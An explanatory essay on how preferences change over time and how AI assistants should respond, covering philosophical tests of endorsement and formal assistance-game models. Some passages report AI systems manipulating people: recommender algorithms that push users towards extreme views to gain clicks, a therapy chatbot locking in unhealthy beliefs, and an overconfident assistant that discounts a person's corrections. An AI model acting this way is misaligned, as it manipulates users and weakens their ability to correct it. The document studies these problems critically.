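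This reply seems right. The loss is also easier to avoid than the example suggests. If the theatre-goer knows in the morning that he will change his mind, he can work out that he will end up at *In the Heights* anyway and take the free ticket, as a sophisticated planner would.

Foresight doesn't remove the disagreement between the selves, however. If the young Fernando gives his retired self a weight of 0.15, he should make the promise, by 5.4 to 4.9. If the retired Fernando gives his younger self 0.15, keeping the money wins by 9.1 to 2.6. Both use the same rule and include each other's values. The combined preferences are still indexed to the time when someone sets the weights, which for a binding promise is when Fernando signs.

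## Asking whether the person endorses the way they changed

If a later self's weight depends on how close it is to the present self, it depends on how much the person's values change and not on what caused the change. Suppose police training makes Aneri value conformity more. She might change because she sees at emergencies what goes wrong when officers improvise, or because her instructors keep recruits short of sleep and humiliate anyone who objects. If she ends up with the same values either way, her later self is equally close to her present one and gets the same weight. But most people would trust her new values less if the instructors had bullied her into them.

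An *endorsed trajectory* is a course of preference change that the person approves of, from a stated standpoint and by a stated standard. Using an endorsed trajectory as a time index means counting a person's later preferences only if the person endorses how those preferences developed, and otherwise continuing to count the earlier ones.

People can be glad of their new values and still dislike how they got them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cashman and Cushman (2020) suggest that moral failures can teach people valuable lessons and improve how they act. Someone who became kinder after betraying a friend may wish they had learned it in another way. A test of endorsement therefore has to specify whether the person must endorse the new values, the process or both. It also has to specify whose endorsement counts, which could be that of the person before the change, after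 it, or as they would be under ideal conditions.

### Approval beforehand

Pettigrew describes Giang, who would like to care a little less about seriousness. Giang thinks his friend Gail has the balance right, and he approves in advance of becoming more like her by spending time with her. If he changes in this way, his later preferences pass the test.

But Giang has approved of only a small change. Suppose he gives seriousness a weight of 90 out of 100 and Gail gives it 80. If he wants to be like Gail, he will want to stop changing when he reaches 80. But perhaps he always wants to care about seriousness 10 points less than he currently does. Then at 80 he will want to be at 70, and he could continue to 0, approving of every step, even though that result would have appalled him at the start.

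We could avoid this by counting only the approval he gave at the start, but that would also exclude many good changes, because people often can't foresee where a series of welcome steps will lead. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is love. Having coffee with a new acquaintance, and then dinner, doesn't transform anyone, but decades later a couple may have a bond they couldn't have imagined. Neither of them approved of it at the start, because they didn't know what it would be.

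Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), explains how someone can work towards a value they don't yet understand. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class in order to learn to appreciate music. The student can't be acting on a love of music she doesn't yet have, and she isn't just after a good grade. Callard thinks she acts on a *proleptic* reason, which is a reason based on a partial, anticipatory grasp of something's value. She treats that grasp as inadequate and expects the class to improve it. If she succeeds, her later self can say what value she was trying to reach.

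This account makes better sense of the student than a rule that uses only her present or only her future preferences. She can approve of how she is changing without knowing where it will lead, and she can give up if the music still bores her. But the account covers only changes that people work towards. Aneri doesn't aspire to value conformity, so Callard's account gives her no reason to defer to the officer she might become. A sense that something valuable lies ahead can also be wrong, and a skilful cult recruiter could produce one.

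Ruth Chang's paper *Transformative Choices* (2015) relates approval to commitment. Chang distinguishes choices that transform a person through their consequences from choices that transform a person through the act of choosing. The second kind can arise when two options are *on a par*. Suppose someone finds a career in music neither better nor worse than one in physics. If the careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in physics would settle the question. If the higher salary doesn't settle it, the careers are on a par. Chang thinks the person can then commit to one, and that the commitment itself gives them a new reason to pursue it. Someone who commits to music in this way helps make themselves a person for whom music matters more.

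Chang's account is useful because the person doesn't have to discover which career their true self prefers. But they could just as well have committed to physics, so the account allows either life. It also doesn't settle whether someone should defer to values they never committed to but acquired from an illness, a war or an employer.

A test that relies only on approval beforehand gives the earlier self a veto. That would suit Pyotr, the young socialist who feared becoming bourgeois, but it would also suit a bigot who dreads becoming tolerant. If the bigot later makes friends with the people he despised and changes his mind, under this test we would keep using his old preferences, because his earlier self would have hated the change. The test also excludes Brenda's conversion in front of the *Pietà*, which she neither planned nor approved of in advance. Approval beforehand is therefore good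 evidence in favour of a change, but a lack of it is much weaker evidence against one.

### Approval afterwards

Asking people whether they approve of a change after it has happened avoids giving the earlier self a veto. But this test has its own fault, which is clearest in the debate about *nudges*. A nudge steers people towards an option while leaving them free to choose another, for example by making it the default.

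In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) examines the test that he and the economist Richard Thaler proposed for nudges, which is that a good nudge should make people better off by their own judgement. The test is simple to apply when people already want what the nudge helps them do. Luke, in one of Sunstein's examples, wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so he is glad to get text messages from his doctor. The test is also fairly simple for people who know they lack self-control, such as a smoker who wishes he could stop. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had some problem with self-control. He calls the survey preliminary, but it suggests that many people would welcome some nudges both beforehand and afterwards.

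The test is harder to apply when the nudge creates the preference. Another character, Mary, gets a cheap health plan with limited coverage by default, likes it and keeps it. If her default were an expensive plan with better coverage, she would like and keep that one instead, so she would approve of whichever plan she got. A third character, Jonathan, likes making phone calls while driving until a set of vivid warnings changes his mind. He now can't imagine why anyone would do it. Unlike Mary, he had a clear preference beforehand, and the nudge reversed it.

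Sunstein accepts that the test doesn't give a single answer in such cases, and mentions the end of Orwell's *1984*, when Winston Smith comes to love Big Brother. But he thinks the test still restricts what designers of nudges may do. If an employer rearranges its cafeteria to promote salad and the staff dislike the salad, the nudge fails the test. When several nudges would pass, he suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people usually pick when they have to choose for themselves. The second approach may be sensible for health insurance, but it replaces Mary's own preferences with other people's.

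Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that asking whether people endorse their choice doesn't give a clear answer for transformative experiences, because they might be happy either way. For example, a government that encouraged people to have children could expect many of them to be grateful, but they might also have been grateful if it had encouraged them to stay child-free. Paul and Sunstein think that considering welfare may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether the two lives can be compared.

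Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects to using "purified" preferences, the ones people would have had without any influence, as a standard. Behavioural economists have found that people often don't have a stable ranking of the options before they choose. If Mary doesn't, removing the effects of the default won't reveal which plan she really prefers. Someone has to present the plans to her in some way, and any presentation may affect what she wants.

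Pettigrew has proposed a replacement test based on his method of averaging. Roughly, a nudge is acceptable if it steers a person towards an option that does well by a weighted average of the utilities of their different selves, instead of by the later self's utilities alone. Suppose, leaving aside the danger to others, that Jonathan values driving with phone calls at 6 and driving without them at 4, and that the warnings will raise the second value to 9. If his later self has a weight of w, driving without calls scores 4(1 − w) + 9w, or 4 + 5w. The warnings pass the test only if this is more than 6, so w must be more than 0.4. Jonathan's later approval still helps to justify the nudge, but it is no longer enough on its own.

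Averaging doesn't help Mary. If she starts out valuing the plans equally and would become equally attached to either, both plans will get the same score whatever the weights.

It also doesn't distinguish between good and bad ways of changing Jonathan. Suppose a terrifying campaign left him so afraid of phones that he valued driving without them at 50. His score for driving without calls would be 4 + 46w, and the campaign would pass if his later self had a weight of 0.05. Pettigrew could reply that this later self is so different from the present Jonathan that it should get even less weight. That might block the campaign, but only because the change was so large. A campaign that used the same fear to produce a modest change would pass as easily as one that gave him accurate information.

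### Approval under ideal conditions

The earlier self may be ignorant and the later self may be a product of manipulation, so some philosophers rely on what a better-informed version of the person would want. On a *full-information account*, what is good for someone depends on what they would want if they knew and understood everything relevant. The best-known version comes from Peter Railton's 1986 paper "Moral Realism", and *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the central passage. Railton imagines giving an ordinary person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of their own constitution, history and circumstances, which produces an idealised person, A+. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were going to be in A's position.

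A+ has to consider A's position because idealising people changes their needs. If A wants to see a film, A has a good reason to look up when it starts. A+ already knows the time and so has no wish to look it up, but would still want A to.

*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) illustrates the account with Railton's character Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. With full information, Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help him and milk would not, so he would want his ordinary self to want clear liquids, even though he has no desire for them now. The same method could apply to changes in values. A+ would know how police training works and what it does to people, and Aneri's new values would count if A+ would have wanted her to acquire them that way.

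Lonnie's case is easy because he already wants to be well. Zhuang's example is David, who is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. If he loves music, it is easy to say what his idealised self would advise. But he may never have listened to music. Even if full information would turn him into a music lover, it isn't clear why the music lover's wishes give a reason to the actual David, who feels nothing about music and might not enjoy the festival. Zhuang concludes that the account has trouble connecting the idealised self's wishes to the person's reasons when the question is what to value for its own sake.

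Rosati (1995) had already raised a similar objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Norlin (1995) illustrates it with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults and has little empathy. To understand how uncomfortable she makes them, her fully informed adviser must be able to empathise with them. The adviser may then want her to be gentler, but she may not care what an empathetic person wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-lover would.

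One reply is that people's ideals also motivate them. Beaulieu argues in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that once we count these ideals, a full-information account can deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be. This works for Giang, because an adviser who told him to joke more would be appealing to his existing wish to be like Gail. It works for the blunt friend only if she has some wish to be kinder.

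Rosati's more radical objection is that nobody could be the adviser. Someone who has tasted both licorice and peach ice cream can easily choose between them, because eating one doesn't change how the other tastes. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is different, because an ordinary person must already be a certain kind of person to appreciate either life fully. Someone who could appreciate both would have to take on one personality after another, and would have no independent personality left with which to prefer either.

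In a 1994 paper, David Sobel considered a solution in which the adviser lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But he points out that suddenly remembering a life from a very different outlook may be unlike having lived it. Someone who has become sympathetic to others may feel only shame when they remember a contented, insensitive life.

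Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to difficult problems, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her argument doesn't affect more modest accounts, in which the adviser knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing. These accounts seem better for practical purposes, since a relative or counsellor can try to approximate such an adviser. But as people's values change, so does what they are capable of appreciating, so even the modest adviser is a version of the person at a particular time. Someone who has just lost a parent, for example, may understand things about old age that they couldn't have understood a year earlier.

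In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed a related idea as a goal for a very powerful machine. The machine would act on the *coherent extrapolated volition* of humanity as a whole, which is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The simplest part of this is correcting mistakes. If someone reaches for a glass of bleach because they think it is water, the machine should act on their wish for water.

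Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition includes changes in values that come from growing up further, and he wanted people's own wishes about how they should develop to govern the process. The proposal is therefore a way to imagine a path of change that people would endorse, without waiting for anyone to live through it. He restricted the result to wishes on which the extrapolations agree.

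### When the order of experiences decides

A person can approve of two incompatible courses of change by every standard discussed so far. Suppose Leila has just finished university. She can spend a year in a monastery or a year working on a political campaign, and could do the other afterwards. She thinks a good life needs both contemplation and action, and currently gives contemplation a weight of 0.5.

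A year in the monastery would move that weight halfway to 1, and a year on the campaign would move it halfway to 0. She will go to the monastery only if the weight is at least 0.4, and will join the campaign only if it is at most 0.6. These numbers are invented to illustrate a familiar pattern.

| | Weight on contemplation | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.5 | Willing to do either |
| After a year in the monastery | 0.75 | Declines the campaign |
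| After a year on the campaign | 0.25 | Declines the monastery |

If Leila goes to the monastery first, she will stay there and see campaigning as a distraction. If she joins the campaign first, she will stay in politics and see the monastery as an escape from her responsibilities. She approves of either first step beforehand, takes it freely, and is glad of it afterwards, so both lives pass the test of endorsement.

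An ideal adviser may not remove the problem. Suppose the adviser has to live through both years to understand them, and each year affects the adviser as it affects Leila. If the monastery comes first, the adviser's weight on contemplation goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.375, so the adviser ends up favouring action. If the campaign comes first, the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.625, so the adviser ends up favouring contemplation.

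This happens because the later experience has more influence in this example. If each year instead moved the weight by a fixed 0.2, an adviser who lived through both would end up at 0.5 in either order. But after one year Leila would be at 0.7 or 0.3, so she would still decline the other. The order would then matter only because she refuses, and she could avoid the problem by committing now to do both. Nobody can tell beforehand which model is closer to a real person.

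One response is to accept both lives, so that Leila can choose either first step without going wrong. Endorsement would then rule out some lives without selecting one, as Sunstein's test does for nudges. Yudkowsky's restriction has a similar effect. Both later Leilas might agree that she shouldn't become addicted to heroin, and a machine could act on that, but it would have no basis for choosing her career. Another response is to use Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, which he proposed for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Different extrapolated versions of Leila could vote and trade. That produces an answer, but someone has to decide how many seats each version gets, which is much the same as choosing weights for her selves.

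Order dependence matters more when somebody else controls the order. If Leila's father dislikes politics, he could arrange for the monastery to offer her a place a month before the campaign does. He wouldn't have to lie to her or pressure her, and she would probably thank him later. A machine that decides which opportunities to mention first could have the same power over her.

### Judging the process instead of the result

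Several writers have tried to say which changes in values are legitimate without considering whether the new values are good. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. For her, legitimacy depends on how the values changed, much as political philosophers can judge how a government came to power separately from whether its policies are good.

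In each of Ammann's examples, someone comes to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully and comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make her love it too. Since the new value is the same, any difference between the cases must come from how they acquired it. Ammann suggests the difference is self-determination. Daniel chose the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time. Elsa may have joined freely, but the cult then undermined her ability to do any of those things. In a third case, Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a website keeps recommending videos about it, and Ammann finds this neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

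The comparison is persuasive, and it avoids having to decide how good jazz is. But it relies on the value judgement that people should control how they change. That standard is attractive, but it has drawbacks. Suppose a heroin user signs himself into a clinic that won't let him leave for a month. He approves of the treatment before it starts and after it ends, but he can't stop it halfway through. Ammann accepts that her standard will sometimes exclude changes that are good from various points of view. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the process behind the button somehow made the change legitimate for everyone. She thinks giving up the standard would risk much worse outcomes.

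It is harder to say what being able to stop means. Elsa's cult might leave its doors unlocked once she no longer wants to go. We would then have to ask whether she lost the wish to leave legitimately, which we can't tell from the unlocked doors. Ammann presents her proposal as a starting point, and names parenting and education as cases to test it on. Small children can't choose or redirect their upbringing, yet most people think that some upbringings shape values legitimately.

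In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster distinguishes preference changes that people bring about deliberately from those that happen without their noticing. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's desire adapts to what he can get, though he has learned nothing about the grapes and hasn't chosen to stop wanting them. Elster contrasts this with *character planning*, in which someone deliberately tries to want what is available.

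This explains what is suspicious about the fox, but it is a poor general test of whether a change is legitimate. If Pettigrew's campaigner deliberately learned to accept an oppressive society, that would count as character planning. Someone who slowly became more generous through a friendship, without noticing, would fail the test. Deliberate change seems better mainly when the person has good reasons for it, so a complete test would need a view about which reasons are good.

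John Christman has proposed a test based on a person's history. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they wouldn't have resisted the way it developed had they paid attention to it. Their reflection must also be reasonably clear and free of influences that prevent them from examining themselves. Desires that developed through the slow friendship can pass this test, because the person would probably be happy to learn how the friendship had changed them. Elsa's love of jazz can fail it if she would be horrified to learn what the cult had done.

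But a thorough enough cult would make her approve of its methods as well. Christman's test could then exclude her new values only by requiring that she reflect clearly. We would need to recognise clear reflection without assuming that anyone who thinks clearly would reject the cult. That may be possible if the cult uses drugs or sleep deprivation, since these impair judgement about every subject. It is much harder if the cult works through affection and constant company, as families and ordinary churches also do.

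Deciding that a change was illegitimate also doesn't settle which preferences count now. Suppose Elsa left the cult twenty years ago, knows what it did to her, and plays jazz every night. Under the simple rule, her endorsement fails because she condemns the process, so anyone choosing for her should go by her old indifference to jazz. That would deprive her of something she loves in order to respect a preference she no longer has. Her complaint against the cult gives her a claim to an apology or compensation, and perhaps to help in changing back if she wants it. If she doesn't, a friend choosing her birthday present should go by her current love of jazz.

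## Assistance games with a fixed reward parameter

A machine that works for Elsa every day will mostly have to infer what she likes from what she does, and its designer has to decide beforehand what it should infer. In the best-known formal model of this task, the machine infers a single quantity that never changes.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the model, which researchers now call an *assistance game*. Its two players are a person and a machine. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The game consists of:

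- a set of world states, s, which both players can see
- a set of actions for each player, and the probability that a given pair of actions leads from one state to another
- a *reward parameter*, θ, which encodes what the person wants and which only the person sees
- a reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which gives the reward when the person does a_H and the machine does a_R in state s
- starting probabilities for s and θ, which both players know
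- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

The starting state and θ are drawn at random once, at the beginning. At each step, the players see the state, choose their actions, see each other's actions and receive the reward. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards.

The machine starts with the shared probabilities for θ and updates them as it watches the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it can play optimally using only the current state and this belief about θ, so it can discard the rest of the history.

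In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The robot initially considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the true value is 0.52. If the person makes two paperclips, as they would when working alone, these are worth 1.04, and the robot will infer a preference for paperclips and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1, and the robot takes this to mean that the person is nearly indifferent, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2. Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot their preferences, and the robot has a reason to learn them.

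### A constant or a snapshot

Now suppose the robot takes its turn a year later, when θ has risen to 0.9. It will still make 50 of each, which is worth 50 to the person, although 90 paperclips would be worth 81. Whether this is a fault in the model or in how we have used it depends on what θ means.

θ could be a lifelong constant. The reward depends on the state as well as on θ, and the state can include the person's age. For Erik, θ could then encode that he loves rollercoasters at thirty and dislikes them at ninety, and the machine wouldn't buy him the theme park ticket. This resembles Stigler and Becker's constant tastes and works best for changes that follow from something observable. But one ninety-year-old may still love rollercoasters while another doesn't. To cover both, the designer would have to put a person's current tastes into the state, which the model assumes the machine can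 see. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add that putting changing preferences into the state still doesn't settle which of them the machine should satisfy.

More often, θ is in effect a snapshot of the person's preferences when the game starts, and the machine tries to satisfy those preferences until the game ends. Ten years later, it still serves the person's past preferences, though nobody has decided that these should take priority over their present ones.

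Many practical systems may work like this. Carroll and colleagues describe a common method in which developers learn a reward function from people's judgements and then train a system to maximise it. On one interpretation, the system maximises what people wanted when they gave those judgements. They imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. This is an example of *reward lock-in*, in which an assistant holds a person to the preferences it first learned.

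Some researchers want a utility function partly because it would not change. One told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that it would be "something stable that doesn't change over time". A stable target is easier to aim at, but a function that records a person's preferences at one time stays the same even if the person changes.

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a definition that makes the date explicit, called PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". The machine first looks for its precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. It then works out which of them are human and follows some combination of their utility functions. To find someone's utility function, it looks for a simple function that their behaviour maximises well. If someone picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry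 and a tomato from a full basket, "wants red things" is a better candidate than "wants exactly that sequence".

The relevant people are those who existed before anyone switched the machine on. Kosoy says that if the machine modified people, only the unmodified people would count as precursors, so the machine would gain nothing by changing what people want. But the definition seems to treat people who change their minds for their own reasons the same way as people the machine has modified. The definition would be acceptable only if serving people's preferences at the starting date left room for later moral development, perhaps because those people already wanted to be able to change.

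### When the person changes

Suppose an assistant arranges Rosa's weekends. It considers two values of θ, one where she wants company and one where she wants quiet. Each weekend, she acts on her real preference with probability 0.8 and against it with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, each sociable weekend multiplies the assistant's odds that she wants company by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each quiet weekend divides them by 4.

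Rosa wants company, and the assistant starts with even odds that she does. After 20 weekends, on average 16 have been sociable and 4 quiet, a difference of 12. The odds in favour of company are then 4^12, or about 17 million to one.

Rosa now comes to want quiet. On average, four of every five weekends are quiet and one is sociable, so the difference falls by three. The assistant needs about 20 more weekends to return to even odds. This delay grows with how long the assistant has known her. If she changes after ten years, returning to even odds will take about ten more.

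Even then, the assistant's belief doesn't describe Rosa, because the model has no hypothesis on which she changed. The belief is split equally between the hypotheses that she has always wanted company and that she has always wanted quiet, and either one would make half of her weekends mistakes. Since the belief depends only on the totals, it would be the same if her sociable and quiet weekends had alternated throughout.

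The assistant's confidence also affects how it responds to correction. Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the model, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a machine that is uncertain about a person's preferences never loses, in expectation, by letting them switch it off, and will generally defer to them, because their decision is evidence about what they want. But at odds of 17 million to one, a single decision barely changes the assistant's beliefs. If Rosa cancels a party that the assistant has booked, it will treat this as one of her usual mistakes.

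Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that the problem can arise in a game lasting only a few moves. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. In the position they analyse, the person's most informative move is only twice as likely if they want the first shape as if they want the second. If the robot starts out 20% confident in the first shape, that move raises its confidence to 33%, so it builds the second. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, the person can't prevent it from building that shape.

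The proposed robot treats the person's move as a deliberate signal, which lets it identify the goal after one move in the class of games studied. This works well for a task that takes a minute, because the goal is unlikely to change in that time, but it would be risky for an assistant that serves someone for decades. If the robot assigns a probability of 1 to one value of θ, it can never revise that belief by Bayes' rule, whatever the person does later.

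### Allowing for change

The simplest repair is to give the assistant a small probability that Rosa's preference changes between one weekend and the next. If it has probability p that she wants company after the latest weekend, and h is the chance of a change, its probability before the next weekend is:

p′ = (1 − h) × p + h × (1 − p)

If h is 2%, p′ is at most 0.98, so the assistant starts each weekend with odds of at most 49 to one. One quiet weekend reduces those odds to about 12 to one, a second to about 2.5 to one, and a third to about 0.6 to one. Three quiet weekends in a row therefore reverse its belief, no matter how many years of sociable weekends came before.

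The assistant will also reverse its belief by mistake. If Rosa still wants company, three quiet weekends in a row will happen by chance about once every 155 weekends, or every three years. The mistake hardly matters if the assistant just books a quiet Saturday, because one more sociable weekend is enough to correct its belief, but it matters much more if the assistant cancels a non-refundable holiday with her friends that week.

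A rate of 2% implies about one change a year, which may be too high. If the assistant expects one change every ten years, its odds can't exceed 519 to one, and it needs five quiet weekends in a row to reverse its belief. A run of five would happen by chance only about once in 75 years, although other combinations of weekends could also mislead it. Most of the benefit comes from admitting that change is possible at all, since lowering the assumed rate to one change a decade adds only two weekends to the run needed.

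Another repair is *forgetting*, in which the assistant gives old evidence less weight. Suppose that each weekend, before adding new evidence, it reduces the strength of all its earlier evidence by a tenth, where strength is the number of times it has multiplied the odds by 4. The table compares the methods after ten years in which Rosa has consistently wanted company.

| Method | Odds that she wants company | Quiet weekends in a row that reverse the belief |
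|---|---|---|
| Fixed θ | 4^312 to one, on average | About 313 |
| 2% chance of change each weekend | At most 49 to one | 3 |
| One change expected every ten years | At most 519 to one | 5 |
| Old evidence weakens by a tenth each weekend | About 4,000 to one, on average | 5 |

A third approach is *change detection*. The assistant still treats θ as fixed but checks whether recent behaviour fits its estimate, and starts learning again if it doesn't. For example, it could discard the old evidence whenever at least six of the last ten weekends were quiet. If Rosa's preference has changed, ten new weekends will trigger this rule about 97% of the time. If it hasn't, any given ten weekends will trigger it about 0.6% of the time. Change detection is easy to add to an existing system, but it can miss small changes. If Rosa goes from wanting company most weekends to wanting it on about half of them,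 the rule will often fail to trigger.

The right rate of change also depends on the preference. The Dutch panel suggests that people's settled values are fairly stable over twelve years, so an assistant should be slow to conclude that someone no longer cares about security. Tastes in music or food may change much faster. If a single θ covers both values and tastes, its parts need separate rates, which the designer will have to estimate from limited data.

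All three repairs help the assistant find out what Rosa wants now. That is an improvement if her present preferences are the ones that should count, but the repairs don't establish that they are. They also treat old behaviour as outdated evidence, so they don't allow for a past wish that might still bind, such as a promise or an advance directive. And they track only changes between the values of θ on the designer's list. If Rosa comes to want a monastic life, an assistant whose list contains only "company" and "quiet" will conclude that she wants quiet.

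### A person who is still learning

People's behaviour can also change because they are finding out what they like. Suppose Rosa drinks tea every morning and knows that it is worth 0.6 to her. She would enjoy coffee on 80% of mornings, but her first cup was bad. If she always asks for the drink with the best average so far, she will go back to tea and never learn that coffee is better. An assistant that serves whichever drink she requests most often will always bring her tea, and she will get 0.2 less a morning on average than she would from coffee.

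Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this kind of case in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the assisted version, the person requests an option, the assistant decides which one to supply, and the person experiences the reward. The assistant sees the requests but never the rewards. θ is fixed, as in the original game, but the person doesn't know it at first.

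If the person already knows what they like and only makes occasional mistakes, the assistant can supply the most common request and will make a limited number of mistakes, however long the game lasts. Chan and colleagues prove that the same rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning what they like, because the person's mistakes reinforce themselves, as Rosa's do with tea. A better assistant supplies every option from time to time, less and less often, and otherwise supplies the most common request. As long as the person most often asks for the option with the best average so far, the share of poor choices then falls towards zero.

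A person who learns poorly alone can be easier to help than one who learns well. Someone who asks for the same option after a good result and switches after a bad one will never settle on the best option alone, but each request shows whether the last result was good. If results are simply good or bad, an assistant that knows the person follows this rule can do as well as the best possible learner who sees every result.

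These results are a good reason not to treat every change in behaviour as a change in preference. If Rosa switches from tea to coffee after trying it, she may have wanted an enjoyable drink all along and only now learned which one she enjoys. Whether she learned or her tastes changed, an assistant should give more weight to her recent choices. If she was learning, the assistant can eventually stop experimenting and settle on coffee. In the simulations, the best strategy for helping a learner did eventually settle. But if her tastes can change, the assistant should never settle completely.

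The model also assumes that trying an option teaches the person about their preference without changing it, which is reasonable for drinks. In Paul's terms, the model allows for experiences that are epistemically transformative but not for those that are personally transformative. If an assistant used the same strategy for religious communities and arranged for Rosa to try each one, it might create the preference it later claimed to have discovered.

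### A sequence of preferences fixed before play

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that θ is constant. Its game has T rounds, and nature fixes the preference for every round, θ(1), θ(2), …, θ(T), before play begins. In each round, the person sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward that depends on the current preference.

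The assistant only has to learn how to respond to each thing Rosa does, not what she wants in general. Suppose she leaves her walking boots by the door when she wants a quiet weekend. Once the assistant has learned to keep the diary empty in response, it will respond correctly whether she wants quiet once a year or every week, so it doesn't have to relearn anything when her preferences shift.

The researchers compare the players with the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight, in which the person always signals each preference in the same way and the assistant always responds to each signal in the same way. Their algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that this pair would have earned, minus a shortfall. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall over T rounds grows like T^(3/4). Per round, it shrinks toward zero, from 0.1 over 10,000 rounds to 0.01 over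 100 million. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the total shortfall grows only like the square root of T. The researchers also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63%. This is a guaranteed minimum, so the players may do much better in an ordinary game.

The assistant's algorithm can include a method called Fixed-Share, which moves a little weight from every option to the others in each round so that no option's weight falls too low to recover. This is the same idea as giving Rosa's preference a 2% chance of changing, but here it helps the assistant follow changes in how the person signals.

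The guarantee requires the assistant to see the reward after every round, which is demanding. Rosa would have to rate each weekend, or the assistant would need some other reliable way to measure how well it went. The assistant in the bandit model doesn't have this information. The rounds are also separate, so the model doesn't cover choices such as saving for a pension, where an action in one round determines what is possible decades later.

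For someone whose preferences change, the most important condition is that nature fixes the sequence before play, so that θ(t) would have been the same whatever the players did in earlier rounds. The sequence can include sudden changes, and nobody has to know it or be able to predict it. Rosa's preferences satisfy the condition if she comes to prefer quiet as she gets older and would have done so with any assistant or none, but not if she comes to prefer it because the assistant kept booking exhausting parties.

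The condition also excludes changes that people cause in themselves by acting in the game. If Aneri's assistant helps her apply to the police, and police training then makes her value conformity, her later preferences depend on what happened in an earlier round. The same is true of Pettigrew if an assistant helps him adopt a child. The model therefore allows preferences to change but leaves out many of the choices that make such change hard to deal with.

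Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show why they need the condition. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the person has only two signals, and the assistant earns a reward of 1 each round if it guesses the current preference. In any sequence of preferences, at least one comes up in no more than a third of the rounds. If the person and the assistant used strategies that ignored that preference and assigned one signal to each of the others, the assistant would guess correctly at least two-thirds of the time.

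Now suppose that nature can choose each preference after seeing how the players have behaved so far. If the assistant has a better than even chance of guessing each of the first two preferences, each must have its own signal that the assistant will probably interpret correctly. No signal is left for the third preference, so the assistant's chance of guessing it is at most a half. Nature can therefore always choose a preference that the assistant guesses correctly no more than half the time. However long they play, the players fall behind the best fixed pair by an average of at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of a reward per round.

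This proof concerns the worst case, in which the changes in preferences are chosen to defeat the players. Tastes that drift because of an assistant's recommendations aren't chosen that way, so the same algorithms might still serve the user well, even though their guarantee no longer holds. The benchmark is also a problem. If the assistant had acted differently, Rosa would have had different preferences in later rounds, so comparing its performance with another strategy's on the preferences she actually had doesn't show how well the other strategy would have done.

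### Russell's view

Stuart Russell is a co-author of the original assistance game, the paper on changing reward functions and the 2026 algorithms. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he already treats human preferences as something machines can change. His example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which designers typically build to maximise clicks. Russell argues that changing users' preferences to make the users more predictable can produce more clicks than showing them what they already like. He thinks people with more extreme political views are often easier to predict, so an algorithm may learn to make users more extreme.

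The mechanism is plausible if the algorithm maximises clicks over a long period. An algorithm that considers only the next click has no incentive to make a user more predictable next month, though it might do so by accident. The evidence that the effect occurs is weaker than the argument that it could. In the book, Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he writes more cautiously that the effect may be contributing to polarisation and extremism.

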